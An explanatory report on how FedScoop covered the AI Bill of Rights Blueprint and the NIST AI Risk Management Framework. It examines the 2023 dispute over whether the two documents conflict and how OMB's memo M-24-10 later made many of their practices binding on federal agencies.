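# FedScoop's coverage of the AI Bill of Rights blueprint and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

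## What the two documents say and how they were made

The US government published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework under President Joe Biden. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022. It is a white paper on five protections that people should have when automated systems make or shape decisions about them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, released the framework, or AI RMF, on 26 January 2023. It gives organisations a method for finding and controlling the risks of the AI they build or buy. Both documents are voluntary, but federal officials drew on them when they wrote binding rules for agencies. The trade publication FedScoop covered the story from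 the start.

Scoop News Group, a Washington media company, launched FedScoop on 1 October 2008 as a daily news site on federal information technology, according to Motherbase's profile *Scoop News Group*. In a job notice that Roush (2025) posted as *FedScoop seeks a tech and government reporter*, FedScoop said its daily newsletter had more than 100,000 subscribers and that it covers the area where the federal government and the technology industry meet. The company also runs events with the people it covers. When it started a sister title in 2022, its founder, Goldy Kamali, spoke of "countless events" with defence leaders. FedScoop therefore has good access to officials, and its reports on the two documents rely heavily on what those officials said.

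### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP began work on the blueprint in October 2021, when its director, Eric Lander, and his deputy for science and society, Alondra Nelson, announced the plan in *Wired*. The same day, the office asked the public for information on biometric systems, which identify people or infer things about them from traits such as face, voice and gait. *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021) suggested four possible rights: to know when AI influences a decision that affects one's civil rights, to be free of AI that nobody has carefully audited, to be free of pervasive surveillance, and to have recourse when an algorithm does harm. It also suggested that the government could enforce these rights by refusing to buy products that violated them, holding its contractors to them, or adopting new laws and regulations.

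In *White House developing bill of rights to protect against data-driven technology abuses*, FedScoop reported that the government "may ultimately decide to refuse or ban" problematic technologies. That is somewhat stronger than the *Wired* piece, which mentions no outright ban, though new laws could have included one. FedScoop also described the range of uses that interested OSTP, including face and voice recognition that screens job applicants for trustworthiness. OSTP accepted comments until 15 January 2022. Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues summarised the replies in *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information* for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres.

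On the day of the release, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, all three of OSTP, described a year of panel discussions, public listening sessions and meetings in which they heard from hundreds of people, from high school students to chief executives. They did not mention a draft for public comment, so readers cannot tell from their account which contributions changed the text. OSTP later faced a complaint that it had consulted business poorly.

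The Blueprint has five principles, and each comes with expectations for the people who build or run a system:

- Safe and effective systems: developers should identify risks to health and safety in advance, in the summary of the law firm Alston & Bird.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022), from a privacy advocacy group, quotes the call for "proactive equity assessments as part of the system design". Developers should also use representative data and guard against proxies, such as a home zip code that stands in for race.
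- Data privacy: a system should collect only the data it needs, and only in ways people would reasonably expect, as the law firm Orrick explained in *White House proposes AI "Bill of Rights"* (2022).
- Notice and explanation: people should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback: people should be able to opt out "where appropriate" and reach a person who can quickly put a problem right.

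Lander and Nelson's four candidate rights all survive here in some form. Their enforcement ideas do not.

OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on the text, said in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that the term "automated systems" was chosen over "AI" because the meaning of "AI" could change within a month. He also disagreed that OSTP had aimed the document at the federal government alone.

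OSTP included a technical companion in the Blueprint, with examples and concrete steps. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) describes two of the Blueprint's cases. A hospital model for predicting sepsis performed badly and wore staff out with false alarms. A hiring tool learned from a firm's mostly male workforce to mark down résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". Nelson and colleagues suggested that project managers use the Blueprint "as a checklist", that policymakers write its measures into law, and that parents use it as a set of questions for school administrators.

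OSTP is much more cautious in the disclaimer, where it states that the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint does not change any existing statute or regulation, require the public or federal agencies to comply, or limit any lawful government activity, including policing and intelligence work. OSTP accepts that police may need to adjust or withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. For national security, it defers to the separate AI principles of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

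CHRO Association's *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022), from a group for heads of human resources, called the blueprint "a step back" from the White House's original call in 2021. The Columbian's *White House unveils artificial intelligence bill of rights* stressed the lack of specific enforcement actions. Nelson said in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) that the practices "aren't just aspirational; they are achievable". These descriptions are compatible. The administration announced a set of agency actions that day, which Nelson and colleagues called "only a down payment", but any force lay in those actions and in whatever came later, rather than in the blueprint itself.

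### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST, unlike OSTP, had instructions from Congress. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, required NIST's director to work with public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The Act allowed two years from 1 January 2021, and NIST released the framework about three and a half weeks after that deadline.

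NIST began work on the framework with a request for information in the Federal Register (2021) on 29 July 2021. It already planned a "voluntary, and non-prescriptive" catalogue of outcomes and approaches, to be developed through a process modelled on the one behind its earlier Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* lists the steps that followed: a summary of the responses and a draft taxonomy of risk in October 2021, a concept paper that December, and full drafts on 17 March and 18 August 2022. NIST also held three workshops during this process.

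FedScoop's reporting on this period is more technical than its reporting on OSTP's plan. In March 2022, *NIST takes socio-technical approach to AI bias en route to management standard* covered SP 1270, a companion publication on bias. "Socio-technical" means that people and institutions, as well as data and code, shape what an AI system does. Apostol Vassilev, a coauthor at NIST, called it an open question whether human reviewers offset a system's biases or amplify them. Cynthia Khoo of the Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology praised the publication but proposed judging it by whether it would actually prevent harmful or discriminatory systems.

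In August, FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* covered the second draft and stressed what NIST had changed: clearer outcomes, a new section on who the framework is for, and an explanation of how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. NIST had also released a playbook of suggested actions, though at that point it covered only two of the framework's four functions. FedScoop wrote that NIST had first recognised the need for a socio-technical approach in the March draft, but its own earlier report had credited this to SP 1270, which is two days older. The error is small, but the primary documents are a safer guide to the order of events.

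At the launch, NIST said the framework had taken 18 months and that its drafts had drawn about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. OSTP and NIST had also contributed to each other's documents, as Nelson said at the event. FedScoop's *NIST framework and AI 'Bill of Rights' are complementary* opens with the message that organisations should use the two together. There was not yet evidence that the framework worked, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, asked in NIST's launch remarks for feedback from users so that the agency could measure the framework's effectiveness.

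### One hiring tool through the four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should do its job correctly and consistently, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and mishaps, protect privacy, and keep harmful bias in check. People should also be able to get information about the system and hold someone accountable for it, and they should be able to understand how it works and what its results mean. These characteristics can conflict. For example, a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. NIST leaves such trade-offs to the people who know the context.

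The practical part is the Core, which has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short description of an outcome. To see how the functions fit together, suppose a company wants to buy software that ranks job applicants, and the vendor has trained it on the résumés of people the company hired over the past decade, most of them men.

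The first function, Govern, concerns the company more than the software. The company works out which laws apply to automated hiring, makes its executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, and trains the staff involved. Because the tool comes from a vendor, the company also needs a plan for failures on the vendor's side and a procedure for retiring the tool safely.

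In Map, the company documents the tool's purpose, its setting, its knowledge limits and how recruiters will use the rankings. One subcategory covers how the data was selected and whether it is representative, and here somebody should discover that the training résumés came mostly from men. The company then estimates how likely and how large each harm is. By that point it should know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision, and it may well decide not to proceed.

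If the company goes ahead with the tool, it has to measure the risks. NIST wants organisations to start with the most significant risks, test under conditions close to real use, and involve people who did not build the system. The company could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the mention of a women's chess club and compare the scores. It could also compare how often the tool shortlists equally qualified men and women. It records any risk it cannot measure and sets up a way for applicants to report problems and appeal.

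Suppose tests show that the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 qualified men and 20 of every 100 qualified women. NIST supplies no threshold for deciding whether that gap is too large. The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its goals. Organisations should follow existing law and sector rules where they exist, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance of their own.

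In the Manage function, the company decides whether to deploy the tool and handles what follows. It asks whether the tool does its job and compares it with alternatives that don't use AI. NIST lists four responses to a high-priority risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept. The company might retrain the tool, shift liability to the vendor by contract, drop the purchase, or accept the gap. If the tool goes live, someone needs the authority to switch it off, and the company monitors it, records the remaining risk and tells affected people about errors. The company repeats the cycle as conditions change.

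NIST does say that development and deployment should cease where risk is unacceptable, for example where severe harms are already occurring, but it leaves that judgement to the organisation developing or deploying the system. NIST also warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", whereas OSTP had recommended the Blueprint to project managers as a checklist. Under the Blueprint, the woman with the chess club on her résumé should not face discrimination, should know about the tool, and where appropriate should be able to ask for a human. The AI RMF addresses the company instead, so her protection depends heavily on how well the company applies it.

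### The generative AI profile

A "profile," in NIST's terms, is a version of the framework adapted to a particular use or situation, such as hiring (NIST, 2025). The agency's own best-known profile covers generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the agency to write it.

NIST published the draft on 29 April 2024, together with three other drafts on secure software, synthetic content and global standards, according to Shoup's (2024) *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles*. In its notice, NIST set a 2 June deadline for comments. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) wrote the final text, a companion volume with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which NIST released on 26 July.

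The profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, listed in the summary in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*. Several concern what a system produces: information useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation (false content in a confident tone); violent or hateful material; obscene or degrading material; harmful bias; and damage to the integrity of public information. The others are data privacy, information security, intellectual property, environmental impact, how people and AI work together, and the supply chain of models and components.

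For each risk, the profile suggests actions under the same four functions, as KPMG (2024) noted of the draft. In *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, the law firm Hogan Lovells counted more than 400 actions in the draft, compared with 72 outcomes in the framework itself. An employer that replaced its ranking software with a chatbot that summarises applications would still face all the old questions about bias, along with new ones, since the chatbot might invent a qualification or leave one out.

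### What "voluntary" means

The Blueprint is voluntary, even for federal agencies. A company whose hiring tool meets none of the five principles breaks no rule for that reason alone, and a rejected applicant cannot sue under the Blueprint because it creates no enforceable right. Following it gives a company no legal defence either. Discrimination and privacy laws still apply, and OSTP warns that adopting the principles may not be enough to comply with existing law.

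Congress required NIST to write the AI RMF, but organisations do not have to use it. Those that do may choose among its categories and subcategories according to their resources, so an outsider learns rather little from hearing that a company "uses the AI RMF". NIST acknowledges that the framework alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives" for organisations to change. Similarly, the executive order required NIST to produce the generative AI profile, but companies remained free to ignore it.

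The NIST framework is better placed than the Blueprint to survive a change of government. The Act requires NIST to update its framework periodically, and a revision is in progress. The Blueprint has no such mandate, and its web pages sit in an archive of the Biden White House under a notice that they are "frozen in time". Its practices could last longer if a body with the power to make binding rules adopted them, as Nelson and colleagues had invited policymakers to do.

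## What lawmakers, officials and experts said about a conflict

In 2023, FedScoop mainly covered a dispute over whether the two documents contradicted each other. Two Republican committee chairmen and several policy experts thought they did, or at least that having both would confuse companies. The White House and the Blueprint's supporters disagreed. FedScoop relied on letters, speeches and interviews, which are good evidence of who objected and why. Many of the claims are about the documents' wording, which readers can check because both documents are public.

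### The letter and the replies

On 19 January 2023, Representatives Frank Lucas and James Comer, the new chairmen of the House committees on science and on oversight, wrote to Arati Prabhakar, who had become director of OSTP the previous autumn. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, they wrote that the Blueprint "conflicts with the AI Risk Management Framework in numerous instances", and gave as examples the documents' definitions of AI and their principles for trustworthy AI. MeriTalk dates the letter 20 January, the day the House Science Committee announced it. Edwards (2023), in *House Lawmakers Present List of Questions to OSTP*, gives the earlier date and notes that the chairmen were comparing the Blueprint with a draft of the AI RMF. NIST released the final version a week after the letter.

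The law firm Akin Gump's *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023) notes that the chairmen's staff had already discussed the matter with OSTP on a call in December. The letter added 17 questions, with answers due by 31 January. Lucas and Comer asked whom OSTP had worked with, whether it had coordinated with NIST, and whether it had held repeated rounds of consultation. They also asked what its policy goals were and whether it meant to promote the Blueprint as a model for federal, state and local governments.

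Lucas had a stake in the dispute because the law that required NIST to write the framework began as a bill in his committee. In the House Science Committee's *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), he called the framework one of that law's "central pillars". His stake may help explain the remedy his side wanted, though it doesn't make his objection wrong. In FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework*, committee spokesperson Heather Vaughan said that competing guidance could "muddy the waters". Vaughan hoped the White House would tell industry and government to use NIST's guidance, rather than asking OSTP and NIST to reconcile the two texts.

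Alondra Nelson of OSTP answered for the administration at the launch of the AI RMF on 26 January. She called the documents complementary and explained, in remarks quoted by FedScoop, that NIST had helped OSTP set out practices for "one critical category of risks", namely threats to people's rights. On this view, the AI RMF deals with AI risk in general and the Blueprint deals with one part of it in more detail. The Blueprint gives this some support because it describes NIST's framework, then unfinished, as one way of putting its principles into practice. Nelson also told the audience that the two offices were "really linking arms", according to MeriTalk, but this is weaker evidence because offices that work closely together can still publish conflicting texts.

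Prabhakar also replied to the chairmen in writing. FedScoop obtained the letter a few months later and reported on it in *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*, which carries an editor's note dated 2 August 2023. "These documents are not contradictory," Prabhakar wrote, and gave two reasons. The Blueprint deals with a broader set of "automated systems" and does not define AI. Both documents, in Prabhakar's reading, also combine meaningful access for a system's evaluators with protection for intellectual property.

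The first point is correct as far as it goes, and JD Supra's legal commentary *The White House Releases Its Blueprint* had also noted that OSTP left AI undefined. The second needs more qualification. OSTP wants independent evaluators, including researchers, journalists and outside auditors, to have access to systems, consistent with privacy and intellectual property law. In sensitive areas such as employment and health, it asks companies to "consider limited waivers of confidentiality" where oversight requires them. (FedScoop wrote that the Blueprint "calls for the use of" such waivers, which is stronger than OSTP's wording.) NIST also tells organisations to consider the need to protect proprietary information, but it accepts assessment by a company's own experts if they did not build the system. Both documents therefore protect trade secrets, but OSTP asks for considerably more access for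 outsiders.

Lucas was not persuaded, and told FedScoop that any discrepancies between NIST's guidance and other White House documents "can create confusion for industry". In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* that October, Lucas (2023) still complained that the White House was issuing "reports, bills of rights, and executive orders somewhat haphazardly" instead of building on NIST's work. In the statement that FedScoop printed, OSTP spokesperson Subhan Cheema did not address the wording of the documents, but pointed to voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, which OSTP said built on both documents, and to an executive order then in preparation.

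### The experts FedScoop interviewed

In August 2023 FedScoop published a longer article based on interviews with five AI policy experts, who thought companies would struggle to follow both documents. They included Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, and Hodan Omaar of the foundation's Center for Data Innovation. FedScoop also interviewed Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets and limited government, and Nicole Foster, who directed AI policy at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and had spoken to FedScoop in January.

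Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint at OSTP, challenged the critics to name one specific contradiction. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, also defended the Blueprint.

None of these people was neutral. AWS sells AI services to businesses that the Blueprint covers, and Castro and Omaar are not fully independent of each other. On the other side, Venkatasubramanian was defending his own work. EPIC had co-hosted the panel discussions that informed the Blueprint, and Winters and Venkatasubramanian gave the opening welcome at the criminal justice panel. In July 2023, EPIC praised OSTP's "fantastic work" on the Blueprint in its *Request for Information on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* and urged the office to carry it forward.

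Venkatasubramanian's challenge is a useful test because a contradiction is more than a difference. Two voluntary documents contradict each other if following one means departing from the other. An organisation can deal with differences of scope or emphasis by doing a little more, though they may still be a nuisance.

### Definitions

NIST defines an AI system as "an engineered or machine-based system" that works towards "a given set of objectives" and produces outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It adds that AI systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy".

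OSTP defines an automated system as "any system, software, or process that uses computation", in whole or in part, to determine outcomes, "make or aid decisions", help officials carry out policy, collect data, or otherwise interact with people. The definition excludes passive infrastructure such as web hosting. Of the remaining systems, the Blueprint covers only those that could meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access.

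Suppose a state benefits office uses a calculator programmed with the rule that a household of three qualifies if its monthly income is below $2,500. The software has learned nothing from data, but the Blueprint clearly covers it because it uses computation to help make a decision, and government benefits are among the critical services that OSTP lists.

The calculator's status as AI under NIST's definition is less clear. Read literally, the definition seems to fit, since the calculator is machine-based, has an objective and produces a decision that affects a real household. But NIST also contrasts AI with "traditional software", and a fixed income test looks like the latter. An official could reasonably leave the calculator out of the office's list of AI systems.

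If the office trains a machine-learning model on past cases to predict which applications are fraudulent, both documents cover it. If a factory trains a similar model to predict when a pump will need a new part, NIST's definition still fits, but the Blueprint ordinarily does not apply, because nobody's rights or access to services are at stake. Prabhakar was therefore right that "automated systems" is the broader term, but the Blueprint as a whole isn't simply broader than the AI RMF, because each covers some systems that the other may not.

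The chairmen were right that the documents differ in what they cover, but that difference is not the contradiction Venkatasubramanian asked for. The benefits office can apply the Blueprint to its calculator and decide whether to use NIST's method as well, and neither document prevents it from doing both.

Foster made much the same assessment in January, telling FedScoop that the two documents "don't even define things the same way", but was unsure that this had "massive implications" while the documents were non-binding. Foster thought the definition would really matter once it determined who faced a legal requirement or liability. This seems to be the most careful comment by any of the critics, although Foster's employer had also taken part in NIST's process. Amazon Web Services sent NIST proposed edits to the second draft, including one meant to highlight that AI can have positive effects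 "with proper controls". The final text contains a sentence to that effect, though other commenters may have asked for the same thing.

FedScoop's January article is unreliable for both definitions. It gives the Blueprint's term as "autonomous systems", where OSTP wrote "automated". "Autonomous" suggests a machine that acts without a person, while OSTP also covers software that only helps a person decide. FedScoop quoted the right term in its later article on Prabhakar's reply. The January article also attributes the phrase "human-defined objectives" to NIST. That phrase comes from NIST's August 2022 draft, and NIST dropped "human-defined" from the version it published on 26 January. FedScoop appears to have copied the draft wording into an article that describes the framework as already published.

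Neither mistake created the dispute, because the correct definitions also differ. But FedScoop also wrote that the chairmen had criticised the Blueprint in comparison with the framework NIST published that Thursday. They wrote their letter a week before the framework came out, so strictly speaking the letter is evidence about the draft.

### Rights and risks

Castro thought the deeper problem was philosophical. The Blueprint starts with what people are entitled to, while the AI RMF starts with the risks of a particular system in a particular use. A company that built its programme around one approach might find that it should have prepared for the other.

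The two approaches overlap more than these labels suggest. NIST calls its framework "rights-preserving" and gives threats to civil liberties as an example of the harms it is meant to reduce. OSTP asks developers to identify and mitigate risks before deployment and wants safeguards to be "proportionate with the extent and nature of the harm, or risk of harm". Their principles of trustworthiness, the chairmen's other example of a conflict, also overlap. Both include safety, privacy, protection against bias, and explanations that people can understand. NIST gives more prominence to security, and OSTP adds the chance to opt out and reach a human.

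The two documents probably come closest to contradicting each other on harm that remains after a company has worked to manage its risks. NIST warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice" and lets organisations set their own risk tolerance where law and sector rules don't set one. OSTP tells the public, "You should not face discrimination by algorithms". The hiring tool described earlier shortlists a smaller share of qualified women than of qualified men. An employer could work through all four of NIST's functions, record that gap and accept it, but under the Blueprint the women should not have to face it unless it is justified.

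Even here, the employer can satisfy both documents by setting its tolerance at the level OSTP expects, since NIST does not ask anyone to accept a gap. But Castro had a point that, in practice, two employers that sincerely claim to follow federal guidance could treat the same applicants quite differently, depending on which document they used.

OSTP also sets one minimum that NIST does not. It wants developers to compare a system with the existing procedure, including the people who carry it out, and to treat human performance as the least the system must achieve. NIST agrees that systems that replace human decisions need some baseline for comparison, but calls this "difficult to systematize". The Blueprint would give the employer a clearer instruction, but the employer might not be able to follow it, because few companies have measured how fairly their own recruiters choose.

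### Developers and deployers

An expert on AI regulation, whom FedScoop did not name, complained in January that the Blueprint "fails to distinguish between the originators of AI systems and companies deploying the systems". The expert said this had serious implications for liability.

OSTP repeatedly refers to "designers, developers, and deployers", so it recognises that their roles differ, but it generally gives them all the same duties. For a hiring tool, OSTP expects both the software vendor and the employer to take "proactive and continuous measures" against discrimination. It doesn't say which of them should test the tool on men's and women's résumés, or what the employer should do if the vendor refuses to share its results.

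NIST says more about the problem. It explains that a company that makes a model available may see different risks from a company that puts it to a specific use, and that the developer may not be open about how it measured risk. Even so, NIST concludes that everyone involved shares responsibility for a trustworthy system. It does not settle whether the vendor or the employer is liable.

Neither document could settle that, because both are voluntary. The expert's worry makes more sense as a warning to legislators and agencies who might later copy the Blueprint's language into a rule. FedScoop withheld the expert's name, so readers cannot tell whether the expert worked for a developer, which might want deployers to be liable, or for a deployer, which might want the opposite.

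### Consultation

Lucas and Comer acknowledged that OSTP had collected input for a year, but told Prabhakar that NIST's process had been "longer and much more rigorous, transparent, and open", as FedScoop quoted them. Thirteen days after the Blueprint came out, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022) had already objected that OSTP's process "was not stakeholder driven" and that the office's only formal request for information had concerned biometrics rather than AI in general.

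In reply, OSTP could point to an appendix to the Blueprint that lists six public panels, two listening sessions that drew more than 300 participants, and 130 responses to its request for information. The appendix names the Chamber itself among the organisations OSTP met, along with Google, Microsoft and Meta. The panellists included a senior official of the technology trade group TechNet and the chief executives of Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, and ID.me, which verifies people's identities.

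This shows that OSTP heard from business, but it does not address the more specific complaint. The Chamber was right about the request for information, and OSTP's list does not include a public comment period on a draft. NIST took comments on both of its drafts, so a company like AWS could object to a particular paragraph and then see whether NIST had changed it. Companies that met OSTP could describe their concerns in general terms but had no comparable chance to comment on the text.

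In its letter, the Chamber attacks OSTP's call for evaluators such as journalists to be "given…unfiltered access to the full system". The Chamber assembled this quotation from two separate sentences and left out OSTP's condition that access must be consistent with privacy, security and intellectual property law. Its underlying worry that no agreed standards existed for auditing AI was sounder, since NIST lists the lack of consensus on how to measure risk and trustworthiness among the challenges that organisations face.

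### Pressure and confusion

Some critics thought the White House was steering companies towards the Blueprint, although it was voluntary. In the August article, Thierer accused the administration of informally pressuring companies and agencies to follow its AI policies, particularly the Blueprint. Anonymous industry sources told FedScoop that in meetings with OSTP they had felt pushed towards the Blueprint and away from NIST's framework.

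According to FedScoop, the White House's position was that the two documents had different purposes and that organisations should use them side by side. Its public statements were mostly consistent with that. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes NIST, called the AI RMF the "gold standard" in April 2023. The anonymous accounts are the only direct evidence of what officials said in private, and nobody can check them without names, dates or notes of the meetings. An official who spoke enthusiastically about their own office's document might have seemed to be applying pressure without meaning to.

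The critics' largest claim was that these problems could hold companies back. FedScoop wrote of a possible "chilling effect" on innovation in government and the private sector, and the anonymous expert said that the Blueprint's lack of specificity could prevent some companies from releasing new technology. Castro feared that companies would not invest in AI safety if the guidance was confusing or the effort might go to waste. These are predictions, and in the January article neither the expert nor Foster, who was well placed to know of a case at AWS, gave an example of a company that had held back a product.

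Some compliance departments plausibly spent time working out how the two documents fit together. Showing that this delayed a product would require different reporting, in which a company described a launch it had postponed and provided internal records that confirmed the documents were the reason.

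## How OMB turned voluntary practices into requirements

Memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) bind federal agencies, unlike the voluntary documents from OSTP and NIST. In 2024 OMB made many of the practices in the Blueprint and the AI RMF conditions for using AI that could seriously affect people, though it never required agencies to follow either document as such. The Trump administration later kept most of the conditions but stopped mentioning either document.

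### The Blueprint's first year

For *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) began searching the public records of 15 federal departments in October 2023 for signs that they had acted on the Blueprint before any rule required it. Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs had mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve departments, including those five, had done work since October 2022 that matched at least one of its principles.

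Much of that work probably had other causes. The health department had published a playbook on trustworthy AI in September 2021, a year before the Blueprint. The Treasury appointed a responsible AI official in December 2022, but under an executive order from Donald Trump's first term. Lage and colleagues also suspected that departments were responding to public concern after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They concluded that the Blueprint's impact across departments was "limited to non-existent".

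That is probably a little stronger than their method supports. The study was exploratory, involved no interviews, and did not systematically cover independent agencies or the departments' sub-units. Lage and colleagues also acknowledge that officials can follow a white paper without citing it. Their counts don't quite add up either, since 12 of 15 leaves three departments and they name only two exceptions, Interior and Transportation. Still, if the Blueprint had changed a lot in its first year, more than five departments would probably have mentioned it.

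### From the executive order to the final memo

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed OMB to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) quotes the passage requiring these to include, "where appropriate", six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the AI RMF: consulting the public, assessing data quality, looking for and reducing algorithmic discrimination, giving notice that AI is in use, monitoring systems after deployment, and offering human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. The order credits the two documents jointly, so it does not show which practice came from which.

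OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out in draft on 1 November, two days after the executive order, so OMB had clearly started work on it before the order. OMB also had other legal grounds for issuing a memo, because Congress had called for guidance on agencies' use of AI in two laws: the AI in Government Act, passed in 2020, and the Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022. Those grounds became important when Trump returned to office, since a president can revoke an executive order but not a statute.

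In the draft, OMB gave agencies until 1 August 2024 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using any AI that did not meet them. On page 13, it only "encouraged" agencies to incorporate further good practices from the Blueprint and the AI RMF. Drawing on the documents themselves was therefore optional, although practices that Biden had attributed to them were about to become compulsory.

OMB received 208 written submissions by 5 December and answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). One commenter doubted that OMB could make agencies stop using non-compliant AI. In response, OMB cited the two Acts and its longstanding authority over federal information technology. Others worried that chief AI officers, the senior officials agencies had to appoint, could waive the practices for particular systems. OMB kept the waivers but required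 the officers to recertify them every year and publish a summary of each. It declined to commit in advance to tying agencies' budgets to compliance.

Some commenters also wanted the memo to cover automated decision-making systems explicitly, which would have brought it closer to the Blueprint's scope. OMB refused because such systems do not always use AI. It took its definition of AI from a 2018 defence law and excluded systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". The benefits calculator discussed earlier therefore falls under the Blueprint but not under the memo. The difference in definitions now had legal consequences for agencies, as Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services had anticipated.

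OMB issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), on 28 March 2024 and moved the deadline to 1 December. Agencies could ask for an extension of up to a year. A chief AI officer could waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The minimum practices did not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems.

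OMB distinguished "safety-impacting" from "rights-impacting" AI. For both, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone who had not helped develop it review the results, train its operators, and keep monitoring it. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to:

- check whether the system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and reduce harmful disparities;
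- consult the communities affected;
- notify people when use of the AI led to an adverse decision about them;
- offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out.

OMB went beyond the six practices in Biden's order by including the opt-out, which is part of the Blueprint's fifth principle.

The Blueprint and the AI RMF appear on page 16 of M-24-10, again as sources of additional practices that OMB "encouraged". On page 26, OMB also encouraged agencies to write relevant NIST standards into contracts for generative AI. NIST had not yet published its generative AI profile, but the recommendation presumably covered it once it came out. In September 2024, OMB extended the minimum practices to purchasing through a second memo, M-24-18, which required agencies to ensure that AI they acquired met the requirements of M-24-10 if its use affected rights or safety.

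An agency could thus comply with M-24-10 without reading the Blueprint or the AI RMF. But it needed an extension or a waiver to lawfully keep using the AI without following the required practices.

### FedScoop's report on the final memo

FedScoop's *White House unveils AI governance policy focused on risks, transparency*, published on the day of the release, draws on an OMB fact sheet and a press call with OMB Director Shalanda Young and Vice President Kamala Harris. Its opening summary covers safeguards for AI that affects rights or safety, fuller public inventories of agencies' AI, and the chief AI officers, the same three areas Harris highlighted on the call.

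The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the 1 December deadline and the duty to stop using non-compliant AI, which gave the memo most of its force. It also links the policy to Biden's order and the November draft, but not to the Blueprint or the AI RMF. A reader who remembered FedScoop's 2023 coverage of those two documents would not learn from the summary that practices from both had just become binding on agencies.

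FedScoop compared the final memo with the draft on one point. The final memo required agencies to report aggregate figures on AI uses they need not list individually, which the draft had required only of the Defense Department. FedScoop also gave a good example from the fact sheet, which said travellers could opt out of facial recognition at airports "without any delay or losing their place in line". This applies the Blueprint's fifth principle, but OMB's rule is weaker than the example suggests, because a chief AI officer may waive the opt-out if a human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency.

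FedScoop also posted OMB's response to the public comments, in which OMB defends its power to make agencies stop. FedScoop's readers therefore had access to better evidence than was in the summary.

### What OMB took from the Blueprint

Friedler and Selbst argue that M-24-10 draws more on the Blueprint than on the AI RMF. Sorelle Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, which gave the article inside knowledge but also gave Friedler a reason to emphasise the Blueprint's influence. The main evidence is matching text, which readers can check themselves.

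OSTP's Blueprint and OMB's M-24-10 have very similar scopes. The Blueprint lists three groups: civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities in areas such as education, housing and employment; and access to critical resources and services. M-24-10 defines rights-impacting AI with the same groups in the same order, and much of the wording is identical. However, M-24-10 sets a higher threshold, applying only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action, whereas the Blueprint applies to systems that could "meaningfully impact" people.

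Some of the practices match almost word for word. Both OSTP and OMB wanted testing to "follow domain-specific best practices, when available", in conditions as close as possible to real use. Both also described human review as a "fallback and escalation system", a phrase they are unlikely to have arrived at independently.

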